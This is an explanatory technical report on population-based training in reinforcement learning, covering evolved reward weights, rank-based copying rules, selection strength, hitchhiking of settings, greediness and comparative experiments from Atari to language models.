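# Selection by rank and evolved internal rewards in population-based training

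## Training a population of agents: rewards, fitness and ranking

Population-based training (PBT) trains many neural networks side by side. At intervals, a weaker network discards what it has learnt and continues from a slightly altered copy of a stronger one. The method comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) used it to adjust the settings of the training process while the training ran. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applied it to agents that play the video game Capture the Flag and, unusually, included the rewards from which each agent learns among the adjustable settings. *Science* published the final paper in 2019, and a DeepMind post of 30 May that year, *Capture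 the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), described the work for general readers. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) recently applied PBT to language models.

When rewards pass from agent to agent with small random changes, they evolve, and some kinds spread at the expense of others. The question is which kinds spread, and whether a reward for harming rivals can be one of them.

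### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. A neural network called the policy chooses the agent's actions. Training changes the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to weigh early ones against late ones. The usual device is a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward that lies k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its face value, and the agent learns to maximise the discounted sum, or return:

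G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 at the start if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

When the only reward comes at the end of a game, agents can hardly tell which of their actions helped. A five-minute game of Capture the Flag, for example, contains 4,500 actions by each player and only one result. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way. In the simulated football of *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), players receive 100 for a goal and lose 100 for conceding one. They also receive 10 for each unit of distance the ball moves closer to the opponents' goal. Early in training, there is a further 0.1 for each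 unit the nearest player moves closer to the ball, but the designers remove this reward once the players face real opposition. The designers chose these numbers by hand. Such numbers are called reward weights, and each sets how much reward an agent gets for one kind of event.

### Settings that are hard to choose

Reward weights are hyperparameters, settings that control the learning process but are not changed by it. Other examples are the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network, and the discount factor.

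Reinforcement learning is notoriously sensitive to hyperparameters, as *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In *SoK* (2026), a paper on the pitfalls of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, researchers trained agents with a standard set of hyperparameters and with three variants that each changed a single number. After 2.5 million steps, the agents' performance differed drastically. Settings that work for one task can also fail on a similar one. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a parking agent whose settings worked for perpendicular and diagonal spaces but failed for parallel ones until the researchers changed the learning rate, enlarged the batches of experience and trained for longer.

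In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used nearly a million GPU hours and found that careful tuning often changed which learning algorithm performed best. Their policies learned from fixed recordings rather than live play, so the result supports the importance of tuning in PBT's usual setting only by analogy.

The best value also changes during training. An agent in a maze may at first reach only the first few rooms and learn from those, but its training data changes as it gets further. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) gives this shift in the data as the reason PBT suits reinforcement learning particularly well. The ideal is therefore a schedule of values, but the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of stages. Ten candidate values at each of five stages give 100,000 schedules.

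Before PBT, practitioners had two main ways to search for good settings. They could start many runs at once with different settings and keep the best, which is quick but wastes most of the computation. Or they could do a few runs at a time and use the results of each batch to choose the next, which usually finds better settings but may take far too long. PBT starts like the first method but shares progress between the runs as they train, so the whole search takes no more time than one run.

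### Two loops, two measures

A population under PBT changes in two ways at once, at different speeds.

In the fast loop, each agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its internal reward, which is the sum of the rewards its own weights assign. In the slow loop, the training program measures the fitness of each agent in the population, which determines which agents are copied. In the exploit step, an agent may replace its network and settings with those of a fitter agent, and in the explore step, the program randomly alters the copied settings. In the 2017 experiments on games, agents played for between one and ten million steps between chances to copy, so they learned a great deal between rounds of selection.

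Internal reward and fitness can be different measures. Jaderberg and colleagues presented this as an advantage in 2017, because people often care about a quantity that the learning algorithm cannot optimize directly, such as a translation-quality score, and the slow loop can still select for it. They added only that the two measures should be correlated. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, using reward to grade a single attempt at a task and fitness to compare whole models on a separate set of validation tasks.

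An agent can learn to collect a lot of internal reward and still have low fitness. Suppose two agents play football. Agent A gets 1 point of internal reward for touching the ball and 1 for scoring, while agent B gets 0.1 for a touch and 10 for a goal. A learns to dribble in circles. It makes 80 touches a match and never scores, so it collects 80 points of internal reward but wins only three matches in ten. B touches the ball 30 times and scores once, so it collects 13 points, and it wins seven matches in ten. If fitness is matches won, A copies B's network and reward weights, and the weight of 1 for a touch disappears from the population.

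The example also shows why fitness must be measured separately from internal reward once reward weights can change. A's 80 points and B's 13 are on different scales because each agent has its own weights. If the program selected on internal reward, an agent could rank first because a random change had multiplied all its weights by ten, even though it played no differently.

Real training set-ups also separate fitness from the rewards used for learning. In the dribbling drill of *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), fitness depends on how close the ball is to a target. The learning rewards also include one for speed towards the ball, which helps beginners but does not count towards fitness.

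For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote the two loops as one nested problem. Let ρₜ be the game points an agent receives at step t, and let w be the agent's table of reward weights, which turns points into internal reward:

- Fast loop: find the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ).
- Slow loop: find the w, and the other hyperparameters, that maximise the probability that the agent's team wins, given the policy which the fast loop produces from them.

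Only the slow loop optimizes directly for winning. The fast loop is a means to that end, and the quality of w depends on how good a player it produces.

A toy problem from the 2017 paper reduces this to two numbers, a and b. The true measure is Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²), which is highest when both are zero. The learner can only climb a stand-in for Q, 1.2 − (h₁a² + h₂b²), whose weights h₁ and h₂ are hyperparameters. Two learners start from a = b = 0.9. One has weights (1, 0) and changes only a, while the other has weights (0, 1) and changes only b. Each drives its number to zero but gets stuck at a Q of about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the better one every four steps and then makes a small random change to its direction of search, the pair reaches the true optimum of 1.2. Most of the gain came from the copying rather than the random changes.

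### Absolute score and relative fitness

An agent's absolute score is what it achieves in a task, regardless of how other agents do. Its relative fitness is how well it does compared with the rest of the population, so it rises when the agent improves or when the others get worse.

Selection by rank turns any score into relative fitness, so it responds only to differences between agents. Suppose five agents score 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the last copies the first. If all five improve by ten points, the order doesn't change and the last agent still copies the first. If the top agent stays at 50 while the others gain fifteen points, it drops to second place. The population can still make progress, because the fast loop keeps raising every agent's score.

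An agent near the bottom of the ranking can in principle move up by raising its own score or by lowering the scores of agents above it. The second is possible only if one agent's actions can affect another agent's score, which ranking alone does not determine. People often confuse situations where agents can affect each other's scores with situations where they can't.

In the first case, each agent does its task alone. Most of the 2017 experiments on games worked this way. Every agent played its own copy of an Atari game or a maze, the program ranked the population by recent scores, and (under one of the exploit rules) the bottom fifth copied from the top fifth. Fitness was relative, but no agent could affect another's game, so an agent could improve its rank only by scoring more or by luck. Competition over which agents get copied gives no advantage to hostile behaviour when there are no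 other agents in the game.

In the second, the agents meet in matches, and the results of the matches decide who is copied. Now the score itself depends on who else is playing. The Capture the Flag team estimated skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

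In a one-against-one game, an agent with an Elo rating 100 points above its opponent's has a predicted 64% chance of winning. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating in the population changes no predictions. The ratings therefore measure an agent's strength only relative to the rest of the population, unless the experimenters include a fixed outside opponent as a reference.

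### Zero-sum games, costly harm and spite

Many matches are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. A win counts 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, so harming the opponent's result is the same as improving one's own. If sending an opponent back to base in Capture the Flag makes a win more likely, the reward for winning is enough to explain why a player does it, without a separate account of hostility.

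The harder case is costly harm, an act that lowers both the actor's own absolute score and a rival's. When match results are the score, costly harm cannot occur between the two sides of a zero-sum game, because the total of their scores is fixed. It can occur only in games where the total can shrink, such as one where agents gather apples from a shared field and each keeps what it gathers.

Suppose agent A has 10 apples, agent B has 12, and the agent with fewer apples will copy the other. A can give up one apple to destroy five of B's. If it does, the scores become 9 and 7. This lowers A's absolute score but raises its relative fitness, so A now ranks first and B copies it.

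Biologists reserve the word "spite" for harm that also lowers the actor's own lifetime fitness. A's earlier act was not spite, because A gave up an apple but gained a copy. With a third agent, the same act can be spite. Suppose A has 14 apples, B has 12 and C has 13.5, and only the agent with the most apples leaves copies. If A again gives up one apple to destroy five of B's, A falls to 13 and C takes first place. A has then lost its copies as well as an apple, so the act is spite in the biologists' sense, and C benefits from it.

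None of these agents needs to aim at a higher rank. An agent learns from its internal reward, and if its reward weights include a bonus for a rival's loss, the fast loop will teach it to cause such losses, whether or not they help it to spread. The slow loop then selects for or against the bonus according to its effect on fitness. PBT tuned a related weight from the start. In the 2017 experiments, it adjusted how much an intrinsic reward, one generated inside the agent, counted for one type of Atari agent. In Capture the Flag, PBT could change the whole table of reward weights. The apple examples suggest that when agents copy such weights, the ones that ranking favours will depend on the game, the number of rivals and the rule for copying.

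## How the copying step works and how strongly it selects

In PBT, every agent runs the same short program. Each agent has a network θ, a list of settings h, its latest fitness p and a count t of how long it has trained. In the 2017 version by Jaderberg and colleagues, an agent repeats these steps until training ends:

1. Step: improve θ by one step of ordinary learning, using the settings h.
2. Eval: measure the fitness p of the network.
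3. Ready: check whether the agent has trained for long enough since its settings last changed. If not, go straight to line 6.
4. Exploit: compare p with the fitness of other agents, and either keep θ and h or replace both with another agent's.
5. Explore: if the network changed in line 4, randomly alter the copied settings and measure fitness again.
6. Update: record θ, h, p and the new count where other agents can read them.

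At the end, the program returns the network with the highest fitness.

The evolving reward weights are part of h, so they affect the agent only through line 1. Eval only has to return a number that the program can compare with other agents' numbers. It need not be differentiable, so nobody has to be able to calculate how a tiny change to the network would alter it. It can also differ from the internal reward, as in the football example. In the 2017 experiments on games, the number was an agent's average score over its last ten episodes.

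The ready check exists because an agent that has just copied another has almost the same network as its donor, and its altered settings have not yet had time to affect its score. The interval between chances to copy was 2,000 learning steps for machine translation and 5,000 for image generators.

Line 5 applies only to agents that have just copied. An agent that never copies keeps its original settings for the whole run, so new settings appear only in altered copies of other agents. Later versions also alter some agents' settings without copying. Xu and colleagues report that DexPBT does this for middle-ranked agents, leaving their networks unchanged. Their own later method, for language models, does the same for low-ranked models that are only slightly behind the best.

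The agents need only shared file storage, so no central program has to pause and synchronize them. Each agent saves its network, settings and score there. An agent that copies another loads its files and continues training, while the copied agent keeps training unaffected.

The drawback of this convenience is that agents may have done different amounts of training when they are compared. Xu and colleagues point out that comparing everyone's latest network favours agents that have used more computing time over agents that use it well. Their method instead compares models at equal running time, and a model that copies another keeps its own running-time count. Jaderberg and colleagues also suggested a halfway arrangement, in which agents train separately for a fixed number of steps and copying starts once most of them have finished.

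### What copying adds

The toy problem in the 2017 paper uses Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²). One learner changes only a and the other changes only b, so each gets stuck on its own. Calculating a few rounds from a = b = 0.9 shows how copying helps both learners improve further.

Suppose four steps of learning halve the number a learner is changing. After four steps, the a-learner has a = 0.45 and b = 0.9, the b-learner has the reverse, and both have a Q of 0.19. To break the tie, the b-learner copies the a-learner's numbers. After four more steps, the a-learner has a = 0.225 and b = 0.9, for a Q of 0.34, while the b-learner has 0.45 for both numbers and a Q of 0.80. The a-learner then copies the b-learner's numbers and continues from there. Each learner keeps picking up the other's progress, and Q approaches 1.2.

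In this example, the learners copy each other's numbers but keep their own settings, which are the weights that decide which number each learner changes. If they also copied the settings and never altered them, both would end up changing only a and would stall at a Q of 0.39. Since copying worked well in the 2017 test even without random changes, the learners there presumably kept their own settings. Full PBT also copies the settings and relies on the explore step to make them differ again.

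### Rules for copying

Jaderberg and colleagues used three exploit rules. One of them, truncation selection, ranks the whole population by score. Each agent in the bottom 20% picks an agent uniformly at random from the top 20% and copies its network and settings. The middle 60% carry on as they are. In a population of 40, eight agents copy and eight are possible donors. The cutoff can vary, and *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* uses 25%.

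The other two rules use pairwise selection, in which an agent compares itself with one randomly chosen rival. In a binary tournament, the agent copies the rival if the rival's score is better, however small the difference. Jaderberg and colleagues tried this rule on generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator.

T-test selection asks for stronger evidence. The agent compares its last ten episode scores with the rival's last ten, using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would readily explain. It copies only if the rival's average is higher and the difference passes the test. The test statistic is the gap between the averages divided by its standard error:

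t = (rival's average − own average) / √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how much each agent's scores vary from one episode to the next. If both are 20 points, the standard error is about 9 points, and a two-sided test at the usual 5% level requires a gap of about 19. A rival that averages 15 points more would not replace the agent under this rule, but would in a binary tournament.

The Capture the Flag agents also used pairwise selection rather than truncation, with an estimated probability of winning in place of the t-test.

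Under all these rules, how far behind an agent is makes no difference once it qualifies to copy. Under truncation, the gap doesn't affect who qualifies either, so the bottom fifth must copy even if the whole population is within one point. Xu and colleagues avoid this by replacing a model only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best model by more than a set margin. They adopted the stricter rule because their fitness measurements are noisy and because frequent replacement makes the population too uniform.

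### Rules for changing the settings

After copying, an agent either perturbs or resamples its settings. Perturbing multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random for each setting separately. Resampling gives each setting some chance of getting a new value from the range that supplied the starting values. For the image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues perturbed settings by factors of 0.5 or 2.0 instead.

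The choice between perturbing and resampling matters for reward weights because perturbation multiplies a weight by a positive number, which never changes its sign. If every agent starts with a positive reward for some event, perturbation alone cannot turn it into a penalty. A weight of zero stays at zero, so a population that starts with no reward for a rival's losses cannot evolve one by perturbation, even if selection would favour it. Resampling can introduce one if the original range includes such values.

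Perturbation also has a slight downward bias. A weight that rises once and falls once ends at 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of its original value, and after 17 rises and 17 falls it has halved. The average across many lines of descent stays the same because the weight rises a long way in a few of them, but in a typical line it falls. A reward weight can therefore fall modestly without any selection against it.

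### The strength of selection

The calculation below gives the improvement in a population's scores from one round of copying. It is new to this report and does not come from the 2017 paper. It assumes that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that all agents copy at the same moment, and it leaves out learning and the explore step. The improvement is given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average.

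Truncation selection replaces the bottom fifth of agents with copies of agents from the top fifth. If scores are normally distributed, the top fifth averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom fifth averages 1.40 below it, so each replacement raises the score by 2.80 standard deviations on average. Since a fifth of the agents are replaced, the population's mean rises by 0.2 × 2.80 = 0.56 standard deviations.

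In a binary tournament, each agent ends the round with the better of two scores, its own and a random rival's. The better of two independent normal scores is on average 1/√π (about 0.564) standard deviations above the mean. If a population starts with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, either rule raises the mean to about 55.6.

The t-test rule is a tournament that blocks some of the copying, so it selects less strongly. The gain falls to 0.44 if the test in effect requires a gap of one standard deviation, and to 0.21 if it requires a gap of two.

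Truncation and the binary tournament produce almost the same gain but distribute it differently. Under truncation, an agent in the bottom fifth has no copies of its network left in the population after one round. An agent in the middle has one, the original. An agent in the top fifth has an average of two, the original and one copy made by another agent.

In a tournament, let u be the fraction of the population that an agent beats. The agent keeps its own network with probability u. On average, one other agent draws it as a rival and copies its network with probability u. The expected number of copies of its network is therefore 2u, which rises evenly from zero for the worst agent to two for the best.

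| Share of the population the agent beats | Expected copies under truncation | Expected copies under a binary tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

Under truncation, an agent that climbs from the 30% mark to the 70% mark gains no expected copies. A climb from 79% to 81% doubles its expected copies, and a climb from 19% to 21% saves it from replacement. In a tournament, each place an agent climbs adds the same number of expected copies, about 0.05 in a population of 40.

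The tournament also replaces many more networks, with half of the agents overwriting theirs in each round, compared with a fifth under truncation. The middle-ranked agent has an even chance of losing its network, while under truncation it always keeps it. Some overwritten networks survive as copies in other agents, but about 37% of all networks disappear from the population in a tournament round, compared with 20% under truncation.

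Research on genetic algorithms, which evolve candidate solutions by copying and random change, supports these figures. Researchers in that field define selection intensity as the rise in the mean divided by the standard deviation. In *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, Cantú-Paz derived formulas for algorithms that replace only part of the population in each round. The formulas separate the effect of choosing good parents from the effect of deleting bad individuals. When the best fifth replaces the worst fifth, each effect contributes 0.28, for the same total of 0.56. For binary tournaments, Cantú-Paz gives 0.5642.

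The even rise in copies with rank also occurs in tournament selection. Blickle and Thiele (1995) proved that the expected fitness distribution from binary tournaments corresponds to that from ranking selection, which allots copies by rank. Stillwell's (2001) thesis tabulates the results of their later work on copies per rank. With two contestants, the tournament formula gives the same straight line, from nearly zero copies to nearly two.

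"Truncation selection" means something different in PBT than in the textbook version that Stillwell describes. In the textbook version, the top fifth refill the entire population, so each leaves five copies and the rest leave none. This raises the mean by 1.40 standard deviations, two and a half times as much as PBT's version, which replaces only the bottom fifth. Results about the textbook rule therefore may not apply to PBT.

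Cantú-Paz also warns that two rules with the same intensity can leave different amounts of variety, and later rounds depend on that variety. Here the difference is negligible. Truncation reduces the variance of the scores (the square of the standard deviation) to 69% of its original value, and a tournament reduces it to 68%. With less variance, the next round would gain less unless learning or the explore step added new differences.

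Selection of this strength can spread one agent's settings quickly. Suppose one agent in a population of 40 is better than all the others, and its copies stay better. Under truncation, the number of copies doubles each round, on average, until they fill the top fifth after three rounds. The number then grows by eight a round, so the copies fill the population after seven rounds in total. Under tournament selection, this takes about eight rounds. Real populations take longer because agents keep learning and their ranks change.

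### How luck affects the ranking

These calculations use measured scores, which include luck. Suppose true skill has a standard deviation of 10 points across the population, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 30 points across episodes. An average over ten episodes then has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so almost half of the variance in the ranking scores is luck. One round raises true skill by about 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.56, because some of the copied agents scored well by luck.

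Luck can also change which behaviour wins. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, studied a dice game in which players keep rolling and add up the points, but lose everything if they roll a 4. Each strategy was to stop at a target of 10, 16 or 22 points. They ran populations of 100 players for 1,000 generations under different selection rules.

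The population settled on the riskiest target, 22, when only the top 10% were copied, and on the safest, 10, when the top half were. With two-player tournaments, it leaned towards 16, though the mix of targets kept shifting. In their mathematical model, Goschin and colleagues proved that textbook truncation favours whichever strategy has the highest score at the cut-off. With a 10% cut-off, that is the score a strategy reaches or beats one time in ten, however badly it does the rest of the time.

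PBT's truncation removes bad runs as well as copying good ones. A strategy's expected share of the population grows with its chance of finishing in the top fifth and shrinks with its chance of finishing in the bottom fifth. If a risky strategy makes both equally likely, it gains nothing on average from the risk. Averaging scores over ten episodes further reduces the effect of risk. A risky strategy can still gain share if it finishes in the top fifth more often than in the bottom fifth, even when its average score is lower than a safer strategy's.

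### Reward weights travel with the network

When an agent copies another, it takes both the donor's reward weights and everything the donor's network has learned, so it is hard to tell why a reward weight has spread. The weight may have helped an agent learn to play well, or it may have belonged to an agent that was good for other reasons. Geneticists call the second process hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

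Suppose agent C has a fitness of 70 and reward weights that help it gain 2 points between one chance to copy and the next. Agent D has a fitness of 40 because its network started badly, but its reward weights help it gain 5 points in the same time. Without copying, D would catch up with C after ten intervals. But if D is in the bottom fifth and C is in the top fifth, D may copy C at the first opportunity and replace its better reward weights with C's worse ones.

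Copying a network also copies its settings, so settings can spread just because they are attached to a good network. Early luck makes this more likely. In the 2017 experiments, an agent that happened to explore its surroundings well soon passed its network to others, and the whole population benefited. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* found that copying can improve performance significantly even when there are no settings to tune.

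Over time, copying makes the comparison between agents fairer. Suppose two agents copy the same donor, and the explore step multiplies one reward weight by 0.8 in the first agent and 1.2 in the second. They start with identical networks, so the inherited network can't be why one later performs better. The reason could still be luck or the other settings, which the explore step changed at the same time. An agent with ten reward weights might succeed because of just one of them and still pass on all ten.

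Xu and colleagues loosen this link with crossover, a technique from genetic algorithms. A model that copies another takes the whole network, but it takes each of the donor's settings only half the time and otherwise keeps its own. Two of the donor's settings therefore arrive together only a quarter of the time. This is a drawback if they work well only as a pair, but it also means that useless settings spread less easily.

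Some versions of PBT do not pass on settings. In *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), nine agents trained in parallel, and each was compared with a random rival by a t-test at the 5% level. The loser copied the rival's network but kept its own settings, so a good network could move from one set of settings to another. If reward weights were among those settings, they could not spread. In *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (2021), weak agents chosen by truncation copy a strong agent's network, and the program then selects new settings for them. A reward weight would spread there only if the method for selecting settings kept choosing it.

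The time between chances to copy also matters. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, analysed the extreme case in which networks learn so fast between rounds that their starting points no longer matter. Each choice of settings h then leads to its own typical spread of networks, and selection acts on what they call the effective fitness:

effective fitness of h = average of F(θ, h) over the networks θ that training under h produces

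F is the fitness of a single agent. In this limit, the network an agent starts from has no lasting effect, so settings spread according to the quality of the networks they produce, without hitchhiking on inherited ones. Borghi and colleagues proved that if one choice of settings has the highest effective fitness and selection is strong enough, the population's average moves towards it.

Their model only approximates the rules above. It picks donors with probability proportional to the exponential of their fitness, so the size of a lead matters as well as the rank. More importantly, PBT is useful largely because agents build on the donor's skills after copying instead of starting afresh, and this lets a reward weight benefit from a network it did little to create.

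Short intervals add a further bias towards settings that help immediately. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) showed this for the learning rate in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. Lowering the learning rate usually improves performance right away, so PBT tends to lower it too early, which harms the final result. Similarly, a reward weight that teaches a quick trick could spread ahead of one that teaches a better skill that takes longer to learn.

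Agreement within a population is weak evidence that a reward weight is good. Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of their agents in an Atari experiment and an image-generation experiment, and in each, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent. When one agent's descendants take over, they all inherit its reward weights, including any that had no effect on play, and differ only through later changes. It is stronger evidence if the same reward weight rises in several populations that started from different random networks, because the weight is unlikely to have been attached to the winning network by chance every time. A more direct test would give identical copies of one network different reward weights, train them for equally long and compare their fitness.

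## Experiments that compare copying rules

Researchers test the copying step by training one population with it and another of the same size without it. The second population usually uses random search, in which each agent keeps the random settings it started with. In the experiments below, every agent works on its task alone, so the results can show how ranking selects settings and how well the resulting agents perform, but not whether ranking favours agents that harm others.

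### PBT against independent runs

Jaderberg and colleagues made this comparison in 2017 on three sets of games. They trained both populations for the same number of steps and reported the score of each population's best agent as a percentage of a human player's.

| Games | Agents | Random search | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels, mostly 3D mazes | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
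| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | 36% | 39% |

PBT's gains were uneven. In DeepMind Lab, it did better on 12 levels, the same on one and slightly worse on two. Its score in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 6,506 to 9,001, then a record for an agent given only the screen's pixels. In translation, it improved slightly on a model with heavily tuned settings, from 22.30 to 22.65 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

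PBT is now a common tool in reinforcement learning. The open-source computing library Ray includes a version, explained in Ray's guide *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization*. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* cites uses of PBT for Atari agents, simulated football and, in 2025, self-driving. Xu and colleagues say PBT has seen little use with language models.

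Their own test in 2026 compared a population of eight language models trained with PBT to eight independent runs on four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use. The PBT population had the higher average on all four. On a set of logic puzzles with well-tuned starting settings, its average accuracy was 77.6%, against 75.4% for the independent runs. The best models from each group were almost equal, at 78.1% and 78.0%, because copying had mainly improved the weaker models.

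Xu and colleagues then started both groups from plausible but poor settings, including a learning rate that was too high. The independent runs improved at first and then fell to an average of 40.9%, while the PBT population reached 76.4%. Models that copy one another share ancestors, so the PBT average is closer to one independent result than to eight, but a gap of 35 points is still hard to attribute to chance.

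### Population size and the share replaced

PBT was unreliable in small populations. With ten agents, it beat random search on two of the four Atari games and lost on the other two. On Amidar, PBT scored 1,511 to random search's 1,742 with ten agents, but 2,454 to 1,645 with twenty and 3,018 to 2,055 with eighty. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that 20 to 40 agents are enough for consistent gains. They attributed the weaker results to small populations losing variety and getting stuck. With ten agents and a cutoff of 20%, there are only two possible donors in each round.

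Ten members is not a fixed threshold, since the language-model population had only eight. Its stricter replacement rule may have preserved enough variety, though nobody tested the same population under the ordinary rule.

The 2017 paper also compared truncation selection with a binary tournament, using 45 image generators. It measured them by Inception score, which uses an image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the generated pictures are. The best generator scored 6.89 under truncation, 6.74 under the tournament and 6.45 without PBT, so the tournament achieved most of the improvement that truncation did. Truncation also did better in early trials on Atari, but the paper called for more work on the choice of rule.

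*Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023) varied the share of agents that truncation replaces. Its method ranks networks on several goals at once, such as accuracy and fairness. Replacing 25% worked slightly better than replacing 10% or 50%. If scores are normally distributed, one round raises the population's average by 0.35 standard deviations at 10%, 0.64 at 25% and 0.80 at 50%. Under that assumption, replacing 50% gives the largest gain in one round, but it did not work best over a whole run, which fits the idea that heavy copying reduces variety among the agents.

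One of their tasks also involved something close to a reward weight. Each network learned from a mixture of accuracy and a penalty for treating men and women differently, and PBT tuned the penalty's weight. When PBT ranked networks on fairness alone, most of the resulting networks were inaccurate. A network that gives everybody the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure, so a network could rank highly without being accurate.

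### Copying networks, settings or both

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the effects of copying networks and copying settings separately. They trained populations of 20 agents on four DeepMind Lab levels under four conditions. In the settings-only condition, agents copied and altered each other's settings but kept their own networks. In the network-only condition, they copied networks but kept their original settings.

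| Level | No copying | Settings only | Network only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe arena | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Maze with random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Average | 57.5 | 43.4 | 55.3 | 68.4 |

Copying both was the only condition that beat no copying on every level. The paper also reports some improvement from copying networks alone, but this depends on the averaging method. Copying only networks raised scores on two levels and lowered them on the other two. Its average score was slightly below that of no copying, but its average percentage change across the four levels was a gain of about 5%. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences mean little.

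On three levels, copying only the settings did worse than copying nothing, possibly because a setting that suits the donor's network may not suit the recipient's. The same could be true of a reward weight. For example, a reward for reaching distant rooms is of little use to an agent that cannot yet leave the first room.

The language-model experiment shows the effect of copying networks alone more clearly. Xu and colleagues ran a version in which all eight models kept identical settings and could only copy each other's networks. From the poor starting settings, this version reached 70.1%, so copying networks accounted for 29 of the 36 points that full PBT gained. When the models started from the well-tuned settings, also altering those settings added nothing.

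Both teams also trained new networks from scratch with the settings a population had reached by the end. The new networks did worse than full PBT in both the 2017 and 2026 experiments, though in 2026 they beat models trained with the original settings. The final settings are only the last part of a schedule, and the networks that used them had already learned under earlier settings. For the same reason, the reward weights in a final population may not be the best ones for training an agent from scratch.

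### Greediness

A search method is greedy if it takes the best immediate gain at each step. PBT is greedy because it compares agents on their current scores, so an agent gets no credit for progress it would make later.

The best-studied example is the learning rate, which PBT tends to lower too early. Good hand-made schedules keep it high for much of training, because a high rate keeps the score lower for a while but lets the network find better solutions.

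Dalibard and Jaderberg compared learning-rate schedules found by PBT with a hand-made schedule on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. They ran PBT five times with 50 networks, took the best schedule from each run and used it to train a new network from scratch. These networks averaged 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for networks that followed the hand-made schedule.

In reinforcement learning, the drawback may appear only in long runs. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (MF-PBT) compared populations of 32 agents that learned to control simulated bodies. PBT tuned the learning rate and the entropy cost, which is the weight on a bonus for varied actions. Agents could copy every million steps, so there were up to 50 rounds of selection before the first measurement and up to 1,000 before the second. The scores below summarise seven runs of each method.

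| Body | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

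PBT was ahead or nearly level on four of the five tasks at 50 million steps, but behind on four at a billion. On Walker2D, random search more than doubled its score between the two measurements, while PBT gained about 1%. In one Humanoid run, PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps. The researchers attribute this to solutions such as running on one leg, which an agent can abandon only by performing much worse for a while.

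Greedy choice of settings was only part of the problem. The experimenters also gave all 32 agents the same fixed settings and let them copy only networks. On some tasks, this population still performed worse than agents that never copied, evidently because repeated copying had made the networks too alike. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying networks helped, but performance dropped when PBT also tuned the settings.

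Longer intervals between rounds reduced the damage. With intervals of 10, 25 or 50 million steps, PBT usually beat random search in the long run. The best interval was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. However, longer intervals also let poor agents train for longer before PBT replaces them.

### Ways to reduce greediness

Faster Improvement Rate PBT, which Dalibard and Jaderberg proposed in 2021, changes the fitness measure. It divides the agents into groups that correspond to successive stages of training. It ranks the last group by current score, as in ordinary PBT, and ranks agents in earlier groups by how quickly their networks improve once they switch to the next group's settings.

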